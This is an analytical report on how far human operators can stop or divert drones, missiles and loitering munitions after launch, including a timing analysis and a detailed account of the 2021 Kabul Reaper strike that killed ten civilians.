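# Operator intervention in semi-autonomous drones: how far a human can correct errors after launch

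## What a human can still change after launch

Operator intervention is a command that a human sends to a drone or missile after launch to change or stop what it does. An operator might call off an attack because a bus has pulled up beside the target, or redirect a missile because an earlier one has already destroyed its target. Some weapons accept commands until shortly before impact, others accept them for only part of the flight, and some never do because they carry no receiver for them.

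A remotely piloted aircraft such as the American Reaper fires missiles and returns. A one-way attack drone flies to its target and explodes. A loitering munition also explodes on its target, but it can circle first. A cruise missile flies a long route on wings, like a small pilotless jet. With most of these weapons, a human makes some choices before launch, such as a route, a set of coordinates or a type of target, and the weapon then carries them out. A mistake in those choices, or in the data and software behind them, is a pre-programmed error. Whether anyone can correct it in flight depends heavily on the radio, satellite or cable link that carries images to the operator and commands to the weapon.

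### Who selects the target, and who can still reach the weapon

The usual vocabulary of "autonomous" weapons and humans "in the loop" conflates who selects the target with whether a command can reach the weapon after launch. For example, a human can select the target of a weapon that can't receive commands once launched.

The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons (DoD 2023) classifies weapons by who selects the targets. An autonomous weapon system can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and the definition expressly covers systems that an operator can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected. This category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on the target with no further help, so a weapon may count as semi-autonomous even if nobody can stop it after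 launch.

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) classifies machines by how much chance a human has to intervene. A semi-autonomous machine performs a task, then waits for approval. A supervised one continues unless a human stops it. A fully autonomous one is a machine that a human cannot observe and correct in time, such as a household thermostat while the owner is out. A drone that flies to preset coordinates with no radio aboard is fully autonomous by this definition. Under the American directive, it would not count as autonomous, because a human chose the coordinates.

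*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) notes that there is no universally accepted definition of a fully autonomous weapon, and that the literature generally treats autonomy as a spectrum. A single spectrum from simple to sophisticated is misleading when the question is whether a human can correct errors. A crude drone flying a fixed route with no link cannot be corrected after launch, while a drone that finds its own targets with AI may obey an abort command until late in its dive.

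The table keeps the two questions apart.

| Step | Who selects the target | What a command can change after launch | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remotely piloted to impact | A human, throughout | Everything, while the link holds | A small drone that a pilot steers by video into a vehicle |
| Human chooses, machine finishes | A human | Often nothing, once the machine takes over | A heat-seeking air-to-air missile |
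| Machine attacks under a human veto | The machine | A human can cancel the attack | An air-defence battery that fires at incoming missiles unless its crew halts it |
| Fixed route with a link | A human, before launch | The route, the target or both | A recent Tomahawk cruise missile |
| Fixed route with no link | A human, before launch | Nothing | An early Shahed-136 one-way attack drone |

The order does not rank the weapons by how easily a human can correct them. A cruise missile with a working satellite link may be much easier to call off than a homing missile that a pilot has just fired. Homing weapons have existed for decades. According to the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), the US Navy's radar-guided SWOD-9 Bat glide bomb homed in on ships by itself in 1945, and the heat-seeking AIM-9 missile first saw combat in 1958.

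A single weapon model can allow different levels of operator control. A UN panel reported in 2021 that forces in Libya had used the Kargu-2, a Turkish loitering munition, to attack without human supervision. The manufacturer replied that an operator fully performs the drone's missions, but the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) pointed out that the company had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. An investigator therefore cannot determine what the operator could have stopped from the model alone, and the mode used on the day matters more.

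The effect of a broken link also depends on whether the human must approve an attack or can only veto it. A machine that proposes a target and waits for approval will not attack if the link breaks, but one that attacks unless vetoed will go ahead. Even when approval is required, it can provide little control. In *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, Boulanin, Davison and colleagues (2020) warn that if humans merely rubber-stamp the machine's choice, the weapon is in effect autonomous, even though it appears to be remote-controlled.

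Deveraux (2026), writing for the US Army War College in *A Human-Centric Framework*, thinks this attention to the last moments of a strike is a mistake. He argues that humans are always in control of these weapons because they design them, give them missions and decide when and where to use them. That seems right as an account of who is responsible, but it is much less help with a weapon already in the air. Scharre divides control into the ability to predict what a system will do and the ability to correct it when it does something else, and Deveraux's argument concerns the first. If somebody entered the wrong coordinates, the failure was in the planning. Boulanin and colleagues likewise hold that human involvement at earlier stages cannot replace control at the point of use.

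### Four sources of error

The simplest error is wrong data entered before launch, such as a mistyped digit or coordinates from an outdated list. The weapon then works perfectly, and its position, speed and heading all match the plan, so its status reports show no problem. Only someone who compares the plan with the ground can see that the plan is wrong. Software errors are also present at launch, though they can have no effect until an unusual situation triggers them. Scharre cites industry averages of 15 to 50 errors per 1,000 lines of code, and 0.1 to 0.5 in some cases after rigorous testing. He puts the F-35 fighter's software at more than 20 million lines, which would contain about 2,000 errors even at the lowest of those rates.

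Sometimes the data were right at launch and are wrong on arrival, because the situation has changed. The truck has driven off, or a family has walked into the yard. Longer flights leave more room for this. A weapon that matches what its sensors detect against a stored description of a target can miss such changes altogether, because, as Boulanin and colleagues observe, a person's or object's protection under the laws of war can change quickly with behaviour or use, while the technical signature stays the same. (Those laws can also oblige an attacker to cancel.)

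Malfunctions in flight, such as a loss of engine power, a jammed control surface or drifting navigation, are the errors that a weapon's status reports are most likely to reveal, provided that the reports still arrive. A fault in the communications link itself prevents the operator from both learning that something is wrong and correcting it. The American directive lists degraded communications among the causes of failure, along with jamming and spoofing (false signals that mislead the weapon).

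The last kind of error is misrecognition, in which the machine takes the wrong object for its target. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), warns that a targeting algorithm trained in one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another, and that neither operators nor current systems can reliably catch these failures in real time. The confidence makes the problem worse, because an operator who sees a firm marker around a vehicle has a reason to stop looking. A link helps only if it carries a picture good enough for the operator to dispute the machine's identification.

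### What a correction needs

For an operator to correct any of these errors, five things have to be in place at once:

1. a visible sign of the error;
2. a person with the authority to act on it;
3. a working link;
4. a command that the weapon accepts at that stage of its flight;
5. enough time.

Research on AI oversight in general has produced similar lists. According to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), human approval is little more than a formality unless the reviewer has usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the outcome. For weapons, it is useful to divide the last item into an abort function on the munition and a radio link through which the operator can trigger it. An operator can receive excellent video from a munition that has no abort function, or lose contact with one that has it when it flies out of radio range. The operator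 cannot stop the munition in either case, but the two problems need entirely different remedies.

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer must be able both to recognise that action is needed and to carry it out. They write that an organisation creates an illusion of human control when it makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the ability to do so. A drone operator who watches a live feed but has no abort button would be a clear example. Sterz and colleagues add that overseers must keep control of their own attention and actually intend to oversee. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) sets out these two conditions alongside the power to influence the system and knowledge of its state. An operator with formal authority to intervene cannot use it effectively while watching another screen.

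One person may not be enough, either. Boulanin and colleagues cite a formula from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke, in which the number of humans needed equals the number of vehicles plus the number of payloads, plus one safety officer. One drone with one payload would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. The formula is only a rule of thumb for safe staffing, but it conflicts with plans for one operator to supervise a swarm.

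### The time condition

The last requirement can be put as an inequality. A correction can work only if

time to notice + time to decide + time to transmit + time to respond < time left before impact.

"Respond" covers everything the weapon does after the command arrives, including the turn or climb that takes it clear of the target.

A hypothetical drone flies at 50 metres per second. The operator needs 5 seconds to notice that something is wrong and 4 to decide what to do. The command takes 1 second to arrive, and the drone needs 2 more to pull away. In those 12 seconds the drone covers 50 × 12 = 600 metres, so this process must begin at least 600 metres from the target. At twice the speed, the same delays would require 1,200 metres.

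The last abort point is the last moment at which an abort can still take effect. It comes later than the last moment at which an operator can first see an error and still correct it, because after the operator decides to abort, only transmission and the drone's response remain. Here those take 3 seconds, or 150 metres. A manufacturer could truthfully advertise that its drone accepts an abort 150 metres from the target, but an operator who first sees the problem at 400 metres would still be too late, because recognising the error and deciding to abort also take time. If the operator cannot tell a school bus from an army truck on the camera feed until the drone is 400 metres away, no improvement to the abort button will save the bus, though a sharper camera or a slower drone might.

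No single figure captures how long people take to respond, but research on drones in civilian airspace gives some idea. In *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller’s Acceptability Ratings*, Vu, Morales and colleagues split the response to an air traffic controller's instruction into the time the pilot takes to answer, the time the pilot takes to start the manoeuvre, the aircraft's own delay and the delay before the change shows on the controller's screen. They cite an earlier simulation in which pilots took from 1.7 to 7.63 seconds to start the manoeuvre. Those pilots had no other task, and someone else had already noticed the need for a change and decided what to do.

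*Piloted "Well Clear" Performance Evaluation of Detect-and-Avoid Systems with Suggestive Guidance* (Mueller, Santiago and Watza, 2016) reports a simulator study in which other aircraft flew towards drones controlled by 16 military drone pilots. When the first alert came more than 20 seconds before the two aircraft would get too close, additional warning made little difference. With less than 20 seconds, 40 of 75 encounters ended in a breach of the required separation. Most of those short warnings arose because the other aircraft had manoeuvred late, so the result does not establish a 20-second limit on human reactions. Avoiding traffic is also a different task from calling off an attack. The finding about displays may be more useful. Pilots who saw only the traffic and the alerts failed roughly four times as often as pilots whose screen also marked which headings and altitudes would lead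 to trouble.

Equipment delay and human delay count equally in this calculation. Thirtyacre reports in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft C2 Latency during Air-to-Air Combat* that link delay affects a dogfight in much the same way as slow decision-making. Boulanin and colleagues say the lag between a user's decision and the weapon's execution of it can range from milliseconds to minutes. The hypothetical drone would fly 3 kilometres during each minute of delay.

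Scharre writes that a steering wheel in a self-driving car gives an inattentive driver "merely the illusion of control" at highway speed in dense traffic, but may help an alert driver in a slow car. He adds that a human who notices a failure late can still limit the damage. This is possible with a gun turret that could keep firing, or a salvo of missiles of which only the first has landed, but not with a single drone carrying one warhead, which does all its damage at once.

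### Abort, redirection and self-destruction

"Stopping" a weapon can mean aborting its attack, redirecting it or making it self-destruct. Makers of loitering munitions also call an abort a "wave-off". Redirection sends the weapon to another target or to a place where the operator expects it to do less harm. Self-destruction sets off the charge or otherwise wrecks the weapon before it arrives. Few weapons offer all three options, so an operator may need one that the weapon lacks.

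Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, describes the mildest form of intervention as stop and resume, as when a driver pauses an automatic parking manoeuvre while small children walk past, then lets the car finish. A loitering munition comes close to this, because it can break off and circle while the operator takes another look. Circling also lengthens the time left before impact, which every other delay in the inequality reduces. A missile in its final dive cannot pause, so its operator can only change how its flight ends.

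Some weapons also carry fail-safes that deactivate them, destroy them or send them back to a set area when they stray outside their limits or malfunction. Users can set these before launch, as Boulanin and colleagues explain. Fail-safes work without a link to the operator, which is a great advantage but also means that they are not operator intervention. They catch only failures that somebody foresaw. A drone heading for the wrong house would not trigger them if it stayed inside its permitted area and on schedule.

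After an abort, a munition still carries its explosive and has a limited supply of fuel or battery power. Unless its makers designed it to land or return, it has to come down. If it self-destructs in the air, fragments fall on whatever is below. An operator who redirects it toward a field is choosing where it lands, and may have only seconds to check that the field is empty.

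## Reaper aircraft and Hellfire missiles: diverting a weapon after launch

A pilot and a sensor operator fly the American MQ-9 Reaper from a ground station that may be thousands of miles away. They watch the target on video before, during and after an attack, and can keep steering a laser-guided missile after firing it. Operators should therefore be better able to correct late errors in this kind of strike than in others. On 29 August 2021, however, a US drone over Kabul fired a Hellfire missile that nobody steered away during its flight of about half a minute. It killed ten civilians, seven of them children.

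### How the laser guides the missile

A laser-guided Hellfire does not fly to a set of coordinates. It flies towards a spot of laser light that the crew shines on the target. An Air Force account of a typical strike, Creech Air Force Base's *Cleared hot*, gives the order of events:

1. A controller on the ground confirms the target and clears the crew to attack.
2. The crew goes through its checklists.
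3. The pilot fires the missile.
4. The sensor operator holds the laser crosshairs on the target while the seconds to impact run down.

The encyclopedia article *Hellfire R9X* explains that the missile homes in on laser light reflected by the target. The Reaper's laser is in the same turret as its cameras, according to The War Zone's *MQ-9 Reapers Were Ready To Blow Up A Rocket Booster Off California*, so the operator can aim it by moving crosshairs across the video.

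Diverting a laser-guided Hellfire is simple in principle, because the missile follows the laser spot whatever the spot is on. If the sensor operator moves the crosshairs from a parked car to an empty lot, the laser light reflects from the lot and the missile turns towards it. The crew's command goes to the turret on the aircraft, so the missile needs no radio receiver. The crew cannot divert the Longbow Hellfire this way, because it carries its own radar and needs no guidance after launch, so there is no laser spot to move.

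Military crews call this manoeuvre a "shift cold". Just Security, a law and policy journal, defines it as redirecting a guided missile or bomb in flight, away from the point it was meant to hit. A pilot, a drone's sensor operator or a member of a special forces team on the ground may redirect the weapon, usually to spare civilians or friendly forces whom nobody expected to be there at launch.

Switching off the laser would be worse, since the missile would then land somewhere nobody had picked. The crew therefore needs an empty patch of ground that the missile can still reach. A patch far from the target is safer for the people near the target, but the missile takes longer to get there, so the operator has to move the laser sooner.

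Crews have good reason to choose a patch of ground for a diverted missile before launch, when they have time to zoom out, look over the neighbourhood and check a field or a stretch of bare hillside. After launch, the camera may be zoomed in on the target, and any time the crew spends searching leaves the missile less time to turn. If the crew has already agreed on a patch, it only has to decide whether to use it.

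### How late a diversion can come

In Kabul the missile took about half a minute to reach the car, as The Washington Post reported. Several delays eat into that half-minute.

Signals between a distant ground station and a Reaper pass through ground networks and a satellite. Thirtyacre gives the one-way delay as 0.25 to 1.0 seconds, citing a 2005 report. The delay occurs twice, because the picture reaches the crew late and their command then takes as long to travel back. For the human part of the delay, the best available substitute is 1.7 to 7.63 seconds, from the civilian simulation that Vu and colleagues cite. The time the missile needs to fly clear of the target is the least well-supported figure. The 3 and 8 seconds in the table are assumptions, made only so that the total can be calculated.

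| Delay | Fast case | Slow case |
|---|---|---|
| Picture reaches the crew | 0.25 s | 1.0 s |
| Operator starts to move the laser, once told to | 1.7 s | 7.6 s |
| Command reaches the aircraft | 0.25 s | 1.0 s |
| Missile flies clear (assumed) | 3 s | 8 s |
| Total | 5.2 s | 17.6 s |

Together, the bottom two delays put the last abort point 3 to 9 seconds before impact. The crew needs its warning at least 5 to 18 seconds before impact, plus time to recognise what is on the screen and decide what to do. If somebody walks into view at launch, a 30-second flight leaves the crew 12 to 25 seconds to recognise and decide. If that person appears 10 seconds before impact, the crew has just under 5 seconds in the fast case and none in the slow case.

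Newer satellites would save a little time. General Atomics, the Reaper's manufacturer, tested a link through low-orbit satellites in December 2022, and its *Capability Provides Global Coverage That Enables Operations Anywhere in the World* reports a significant cut in delay. An officer quoted in DefenseMirror's *MQ 9 Surveillance Drone Upgraded with High Capacity Communication Capability* said the link cut the delay tenfold. That would save 1.8 of the 17.6 seconds in the slow case, about a quarter of the operator's own reaction time.

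Delay also makes people steer badly, an effect the table does not include. Thirtyacre put 29 fighter pilots through 348 simulated dogfights with different amounts of delay. Even at the shorter delays, they tended to undershoot or overshoot when they rolled the aircraft. At 0.75 seconds and above, they also had trouble holding their speed. The effect on a diversion is probably smaller, because putting a laser spot on a motionless field is far easier than winning a dogfight. An operator in a hurry could still overshoot the chosen patch and lose a second or two moving the crosshairs back.

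### Eight hours watching a car

The Kabul strike came in the last days of the American evacuation. Three days earlier, a bombing at the airport had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans. General Kenneth McKenzie, the head of U.S. Central Command, gave the official timeline in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021). In the 36 hours before the strike, his forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent attacks, and one recurring detail was a white Toyota Corolla. They had as many as six Reapers over a compound they linked to ISIS-K, the Afghan branch of Islamic State. A white Corolla arrived there at 8:52 a.m.

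The driver was Zemari Ahmadi, a 43-year-old engineer who worked for Nutrition and Education International, an American aid group. The team followed him for eight hours and mistook an ordinary working day for preparation for an attack. He collected a computer bag at the compound, and the airport bomber had used one too, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported from the later inspector general's briefing. In the afternoon the team watched men load the boot of the car with water containers, which it took for explosives. According to Airwars (2023), a group that tracks civilian deaths from air strikes, one official told investigators that the reasons to strike included how "carefully" and "gingerly" the driver had loaded the car.

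Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force inspector general, interviewed 29 people for the official inquiry. Its public summary, the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties), found that those involved sincerely believed the car was an imminent threat. It found no violation of law and attributed the mistake to execution errors combined with confirmation bias (the habit of reading new evidence as support for what one already believes) and communication breakdowns. General Said thought the intelligence was probably sound and that the mistake was linking it to that particular house and car.

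### Two minutes watching a courtyard

At 4:51 in the afternoon Ahmadi backed into the courtyard of his family's home, about three kilometres from the airport. The missile hit the car at 4:53. Allowing for half a minute of flight, the team had about a minute and a half between his arrival and the launch, though the official times are rounded. ABC13's *US military admits it killed 10 civilians, targeted wrong vehicle* reports that drone operators watched the courtyard for up to four or five minutes, which fits that timeline only if they began before the car arrived. Officials quoted in Hot Air's *Military analysis raises questions about deadly Kabul drone strike* (2021) said operators and analysts scanned the courtyard for only a few seconds.

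They saw one man approach the car and took him for an accomplice. McKenzie said the team was convinced the area was clear of civilians, and that to reduce the risk to bystanders it fired while the car was stationary and set the missile's fuse to detonate inside the vehicle. In the same briefing, he insisted that the strike was not rushed and said that his forces had lacked the time to study how people around the target lived and moved. Both statements can be true, because the team spent almost all of the eight hours watching the car rather than the courtyard.

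Investigators reviewing the video found evidence of a child in the compound two minutes before launch, or about when Ahmadi arrived. This fits the declassified footage, in which The Dallas Express describes a blurry figure in white beside a taller one in black as the car backs in. "It is 100% not obvious," Said told reporters, as quoted in *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* (Lambert, 2021). He added that a viewer would have to be looking for it, and that he had weeks to study footage the team had to judge within hours. According to CBS News, he was certain that nobody had noticed the child at the time.

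Investigation records that the military released later help explain why. According to Airwars, they describe a video feed that obscured who was a civilian, and trees and a courtyard overhang that limited the view. Airwars found similar problems in other declassified cases. In Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015, a person on the screen seemed to be dragging an unknown heavy object, and the strike killed a child. When reviewers played the footage on a 62-inch high-definition television, they could see that the "object" was a smaller person.

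### The half-minute in the air

Accounts conflict on when children reached the car. A senior military official told The Washington Post that three children approached it while the missile was in flight. The officials quoted by Hot Air also said that a grainy live feed showed figures nearing the car in those seconds. In the family's account, children were there sooner. Just Security's *Questions to Investigate U.S. Drone Strike in Kabul*, a list published soon after the strike, cites reports that children greeted Ahmadi as soon as he reached the gate and that some climbed into the car. If so, children were already in the courtyard when the team fired. The child on the earlier video makes the family's account easier to believe, but does not show where the other children were.

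A person can be visible on a live feed without anyone noticing. McKenzie said that the team reported two men at the time of the strike, one inside the car and one outside, and found a few partly hidden moving forms only when it reviewed the footage afterwards. The Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours* quotes witness statements from the released records, including one from a witness who learned of possible civilian casualties about 20 minutes after the strike and another from a witness who learned at about 25 minutes that civilians had been hidden from view in the courtyard. Within three hours of the strike, analysts believed that the missile had killed three children.

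Three sources told Lillis, Cohen and Bertrand, for *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10*, that the CIA warned just after the launch, seconds before impact, that civilians were likely in the area, possibly including children inside the car. It is unclear whether the military had told the agency that it was about to fire. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer with no first-hand knowledge of the case, told the reporters that if the agency had been asked to look for reasons to hold fire, it needed a way to influence the launch.

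The way the operation was set up made a late warning harder to use. The strike cell was in Qatar, while the general who authorised the strike was in Kabul, according to KTVZ's *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*. The support teams operating the drones could add context only through a secure chat, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported. For a warning sent this way to divert a missile, an analyst has to type a message, and somebody in another country has to read it, understand it and tell a sensor operator to move the laser, all before the missile lands. A one-second satellite delay matters little compared with the time these steps take.

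### Why nobody diverted the missile

Of these cases, the failure to act on the CIA's warning is the one that lack of time explains best. "Seconds before impact" is too vague to compare exactly with the estimate in the table, but the warning also had to pass from one organisation to another before it reached anyone who could steer the missile. In the case of the children who approached during the flight, an alert operator who had already chosen a patch of ground might have had time to turn the missile if they came into view soon after launch, but no crew could have done so if they appeared in the last few seconds.

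A lack of time does not explain why the team failed to act on the evidence of a child in the earlier video. That evidence was on the screen about 150 seconds before impact, more than eight times the total for the slow case, and the team could have held its fire rather than divert a missile. The team also had eight hours to discover its mistake about Ahmadi. Longer observation might not have helped, however. Airwars describes a strike in Raqqa, Syria, in December 2016 that killed at least seven civilians after coalition forces had observed the building for six hours.

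A crew might also fail to divert a missile because it wrongly believes that the link is too slow or that the missile no longer responds. Nothing made public about the Kabul strike shows that anyone involved believed this. The inspector general's summary attributes the strike to errors about the car and the people near it, and does not mention diversion or whether the crew had picked a safe place to steer the missile. His full report is classified, and so is the Department of Defense Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the August 29, 2021, Strike in Kabul, Afghanistan* (2022). It is therefore unknown whether anyone thought of moving the laser.

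Even if somebody had seen the children in time, the belief that the car carried a bomb would have weighed against diverting the missile. McKenzie said his forces feared that the car could reach the airport boundary within moments. A commander who shared that fear would have thought that diverting the missile left the bomb free to reach a crowded airport. The courtyard also stood in a densely populated neighbourhood, as Common Dreams (2021) noted in its summary of press investigations, so there may have been no safe place to steer the missile, and a late diversion could have hit a neighbouring family's yard.

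Successful diversions leave little public trace. The declassified American records that Airwars studies are assessments of civilian harm, and there is no reason to open one when a missile lands in an empty field. Just Security explains the shift cold through a hypothetical example and says that few people outside military legal circles know the practice. The public record therefore cannot show how often crews try it or how often it works.

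A shift cold is meant for situations where the crew has judged the area correctly at launch and someone unexpected then arrives. The new arrival stands out because the crew knows what the scene looked like before. In Kabul, the team had misjudged the scene from the start, by missing at least one child and taking a relative of Ahmadi's for an accomplice. They had already overlooked one blurred shape, so another near the car was less likely to alarm them.

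The recommendations made public after the inquiry all concern the time before launch. They include measures against confirmation bias, better sharing of information within the strike cell and with its supporting teams, and a review of how crews check for civilians. To counter confirmation bias, Said suggested adding someone to the strike cell to challenge its conclusions, according to Air Force Times' *Watchdog finds no misconduct in mistaken Afghan airstrike*. That person could have asked at noon whether a man carrying a computer bag might simply be at work. None of the recommendations covers who should keep watching the edges of the picture in the half-minute after launch, or where the missile should go if that person sees a child.

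## Harpy, Harop and later loitering munitions: with and without an abort command

A Reaper crew can divert a Hellfire because the missile follows a laser that the crew controls. A loitering munition steers itself into its target, so an operator can stop the dive only with a command that the munition receives and executes. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI) makes two similar-looking loitering munitions, the Harpy and the Harop, which share a wing shape, launch canisters and most of the crew training. IAI advertises an abort command for the Harop but not for the Harpy.

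### Harpy: every human decision comes before launch

IAI began work on the Harpy in the 1980s as a weapon against air-defence radars. The crew does not need to know where the radars are. The Aviationist's *Let’s Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022), an article written with IAI's help, gives the sequence:

1. The crew programs the munition on the ground, including the area it will search.
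2. A rocket pushes it out of a canister on a truck, its wings unfold and its engine starts.
3. It flies to the area and circles, comparing the radar signals it picks up with a stored database of known air-defence systems.
4. When a signal matches, it dives on the source.

People make decisions about a Harpy only at launch. *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (Bode and Watts, 2023), a study of how such weapons affect human control, quotes Scharre's summary that the person launching a Harpy decides to destroy any enemy radar within a certain area and time, and the machine selects the particular radar. The Harpy can stay in the air for nine hours. In that time somebody may park an ambulance beside the radar, and the Harpy has no camera that could show it.

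The Harpy automatically aborts its attack and goes back to circling if the radar stops transmitting. The launching crew has no control over this fail-safe, and it would not protect the people in the ambulance if the radar kept transmitting. Crews can also program a newer version, the Harpy NG, to respond to not finding its first target by attacking a second one or crashing in a chosen area.

Not every Harpy is necessarily beyond recall. IAI's brochure *HARPY* (2025) calls the weapon "fully autonomous" and "fire and forget", and mentions no command that would stop it. But Bode and Watts report that in the early 2000s IAI developed a data link so that operators could designate targets remotely. Some customers may therefore own Harpys that accept commands in flight. It is also unclear whether any force has used the Harpy in its autonomous mode.

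### Harop: a camera and a two-way link

For the Harop, IAI replaced the radar seeker with daylight and infrared cameras and added a two-way link with a range of about 200 kilometres. The munition still flies to its holding area by itself, while an operator in a control shelter periodically checks its position. The operator then picks one Harop, directs it to the target area, searches with its video, marks a target and orders the attack. The Harop tracks the target and dives without further steering, but the operator can abort before impact and reuse it.

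| Stage | Harpy | Harop |
|---|---|---|
| Before launch | Crew sets the search area | Crew sets the holding area |
| Flight to the area | No command advertised | Operator can change the route |
| Search | No command advertised | Operator directs the munition and watches its video |
| Choice of target | Software matches a radar signal | Operator marks a target and orders the attack |
| Dive | Automatic abort if the radar goes silent | Operator can abort |
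| After an abort | Munition circles and searches again | Operator can pick the same target or another |

The Harop cannot land safely after an abort. According to The Aviationist, IAI gave neither the Harpy nor the Harop landing gear or a parachute because these would have added cost and weight. IAI's Rotem, a quadcopter small enough to fit in a backpack, can fly back to the soldier who launched it and has a safety mechanism for that purpose.

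A Harop operator's ability to correct an error depends as much on what the video shows as on the abort command. In 2016, an Armenian defence ministry spokesman said that an Azerbaijani Harop had hit a bus carrying military volunteers and killed seven of them. An operator can recognise a bus on video but may be unable to tell who is inside, and so might not have aborted the attack even if the passengers had been schoolchildren.

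IAI says in *HAROP* (2025) that the munition overcomes communication problems because it is immune to jamming of satellite navigation. This is a little confusing, because navigation signals help a munition work out its position, while an abort command travels over the link from the operator. A Harop could therefore navigate perfectly and still be unable to receive an abort command.

Published descriptions also disagree about whether the Harop has a second way of finding targets. Airforce Technology describes an additional seeker that homes in on radars, while IAI's brochure lists only the cameras. If some Harops home in on radars, their operators may play a different role in the attack from the one shown in the table.

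### How late "the last moment" can be

IAI's smaller Mini Harpy, announced in 2019, carries both kinds of seeker. In a statement quoted by Janes, IAI promised operators "control up to the last moment, including cessation of attack at any stage". Control cannot literally last until the final moment, because a command takes time to arrive and a diving munition takes time to turn.

IAI's *MINI HARPY* (2025) lists a speed of 200 knots, or about 103 metres per second. IAI publishes no figures for the delays, so this estimate uses those assumed earlier for a hypothetical drone: 1 second to transmit the command and 2 seconds for the munition to pull away. With these delays, the last abort point is about 310 metres from the target. If the operator also needs 5 seconds to notice a problem and 4 to decide, the problem has to be visible from more than 1,200 metres away. A dive faster than 200 knots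 would increase both distances.

There is also some doubt about when the promise applies. The Mini Harpy can attack radars by itself or attack other targets under an operator's control, and IAI offers fully autonomous operation as an option. The Aviationist reports that the operator can abort in either case. *Automation and Autonomy in Loitering Munitions Catalogue*, which accompanies Watts and Bode's (2023) study, connects IAI's promise only with the human-in-the-loop mode. The difference matters to anyone establishing afterwards whether an operator could have stopped a particular attack.

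An American company may soon produce these weapons. OECD's *Palladyne AI and IAI Partner to Produce AI-Enabled Loitering Munitions* (2026) records a partnership to make the Harpy, Harop and Mini Harpy for the US Department of Defense. Palladyne AI, the American partner, advertises the Harpy, the oldest of the three, as "fully autonomous" on its product page, *HARPY*. The newer designs have an abort command, but they have not replaced the Harpy, which has none.

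### Switchblade: wave-off and recommit

The American company AeroVironment sells the Switchblade in several sizes. The original Switchblade 300 weighs 2.5 kilograms, fits in a backpack and flies for about 15 minutes. The Switchblade 600 weighs 23 kilograms, flies for 40 minutes and carries an anti-armour warhead. The operator watches video on a control screen, marks a target and arms the munition, which then steers itself and follows the target if it moves.

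AeroVironment calls its abort function "wave-off and recommit". The company says that an operator can abort an attack at any time, then recommit to the same target or a different one, and can repeat this if necessary. Defense-Aerospace's *AeroVironment Expands Switchblade Family with 400, 300 Block 20 Upgrades* cites a civilian vehicle appearing in the aim area as a typical reason to abort.

AeroVironment has kept the abort function in its latest Switchblade models, which combine it with onboard software that detects and tracks people, vehicles and ships even when communications are poor (ASDNews, *AV Unveils Next Generation of Switchblade Loitering Munition*, 2025). A U.S. Army order includes new versions of both the Switchblade 300 and the 600 (AeroVironment, *AV Receives 186 Million U.S. Army Delivery Order*, 2026). In September 2025 the company announced the first launch of a Switchblade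 600 from a Reaper drone, with control and relay by satellite (AeroVironment, *AV Switchblade 600 Loitering Munition System Achieves Pivotal Milestone*, 2025). A satellite link lets an operator abort from much further away, but the signal takes longer to arrive.

Public evidence that aborts work is thin. Watts and Bode describe promotional footage in which the Switchblade 600 locks on to moving targets and the Harop strikes fixed and moving ones. Brahmand's *IAI conducts flight demonstrations for HAROP loitering munitions* relays IAI's account of trials for a foreign customer, in which the munition circled for hours and then dived precisely on its target. IAI mentioned the abort there only as a capability. This lack of evidence is no reason to think that the function fails. A munition that can receive steering commands while it circles has most of what it needs to carry out an abort command,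 and footage of an aborted attack would do little to help sell drones. But buyers and the public have to rely on the manufacturers' claims about how reliably an abort works and how late in an attack it can be used.

One of the most useful details would be the minimum height at which a munition can still pull out of its dive. IAI's brochures don't give this height, and the catalogue doesn't give it for either Switchblade. A single figure might mislead anyway, because a Harop can approach at any angle from level to vertical, and a steep dive leaves less room to recover than a shallow one.

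It is also unclear what a Switchblade does if the link fails during the dive. It steers itself once the operator has marked a target, a capability known as target lock, so it may not need the link to finish the attack. If AeroVironment programmed it to carry on, the operator can no longer abort once the link breaks. If the company programmed it to break off, a bystander who had just appeared would be protected, but attacks would fail whenever reception was bad. The advertised ability to abort "at any time" is compatible with both designs, because it presumably assumes a working link.

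AeroVironment's chief executive, Wahid Nawabi, has described a possible future Switchblade that would find targets itself and need the operator only to confirm one. He presented this as a way to cope with jamming, since the drone would need a brief burst of communication rather than continuous control. The operator would still approve the target, but might have no way to withdraw that approval a few seconds later.

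### What 24 weapons have in common on paper

Bode and Watts examined whether automation had changed human control across loitering munitions as a class. Their catalogue covers 24 of these weapons from manufacturers in ten countries. They chose weapons made by established producers, chiefly Israel and the United States, weapons made by newer producers such as Turkey and Poland, and weapons used in recent wars. They also included a few that never entered service. They left out weapons used by non-state groups, and Iranian drones such as the Shahed-136, partly because too little was known about their automation.

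For each weapon, the researchers recorded what sources said about automated attack, human control over targeting and automated flight. They turned first to manufacturers and defence ministries, then to news reports, other catalogues and social media. Native speakers helped with the Chinese and Russian material.

All 24 weapons Bode and Watts studied appeared to have some automated navigation. Most came with a promise that a human would be in the loop, and a majority had an abort function. At least eight seemed to have software for recognising targets or objects. Bode and Watts conclude that many of these weapons have a latent ability to find and attack targets without further human input, and that automation has already reduced the quality of control over individual attacks. They call for a treaty to preserve direct human assessment of each target.

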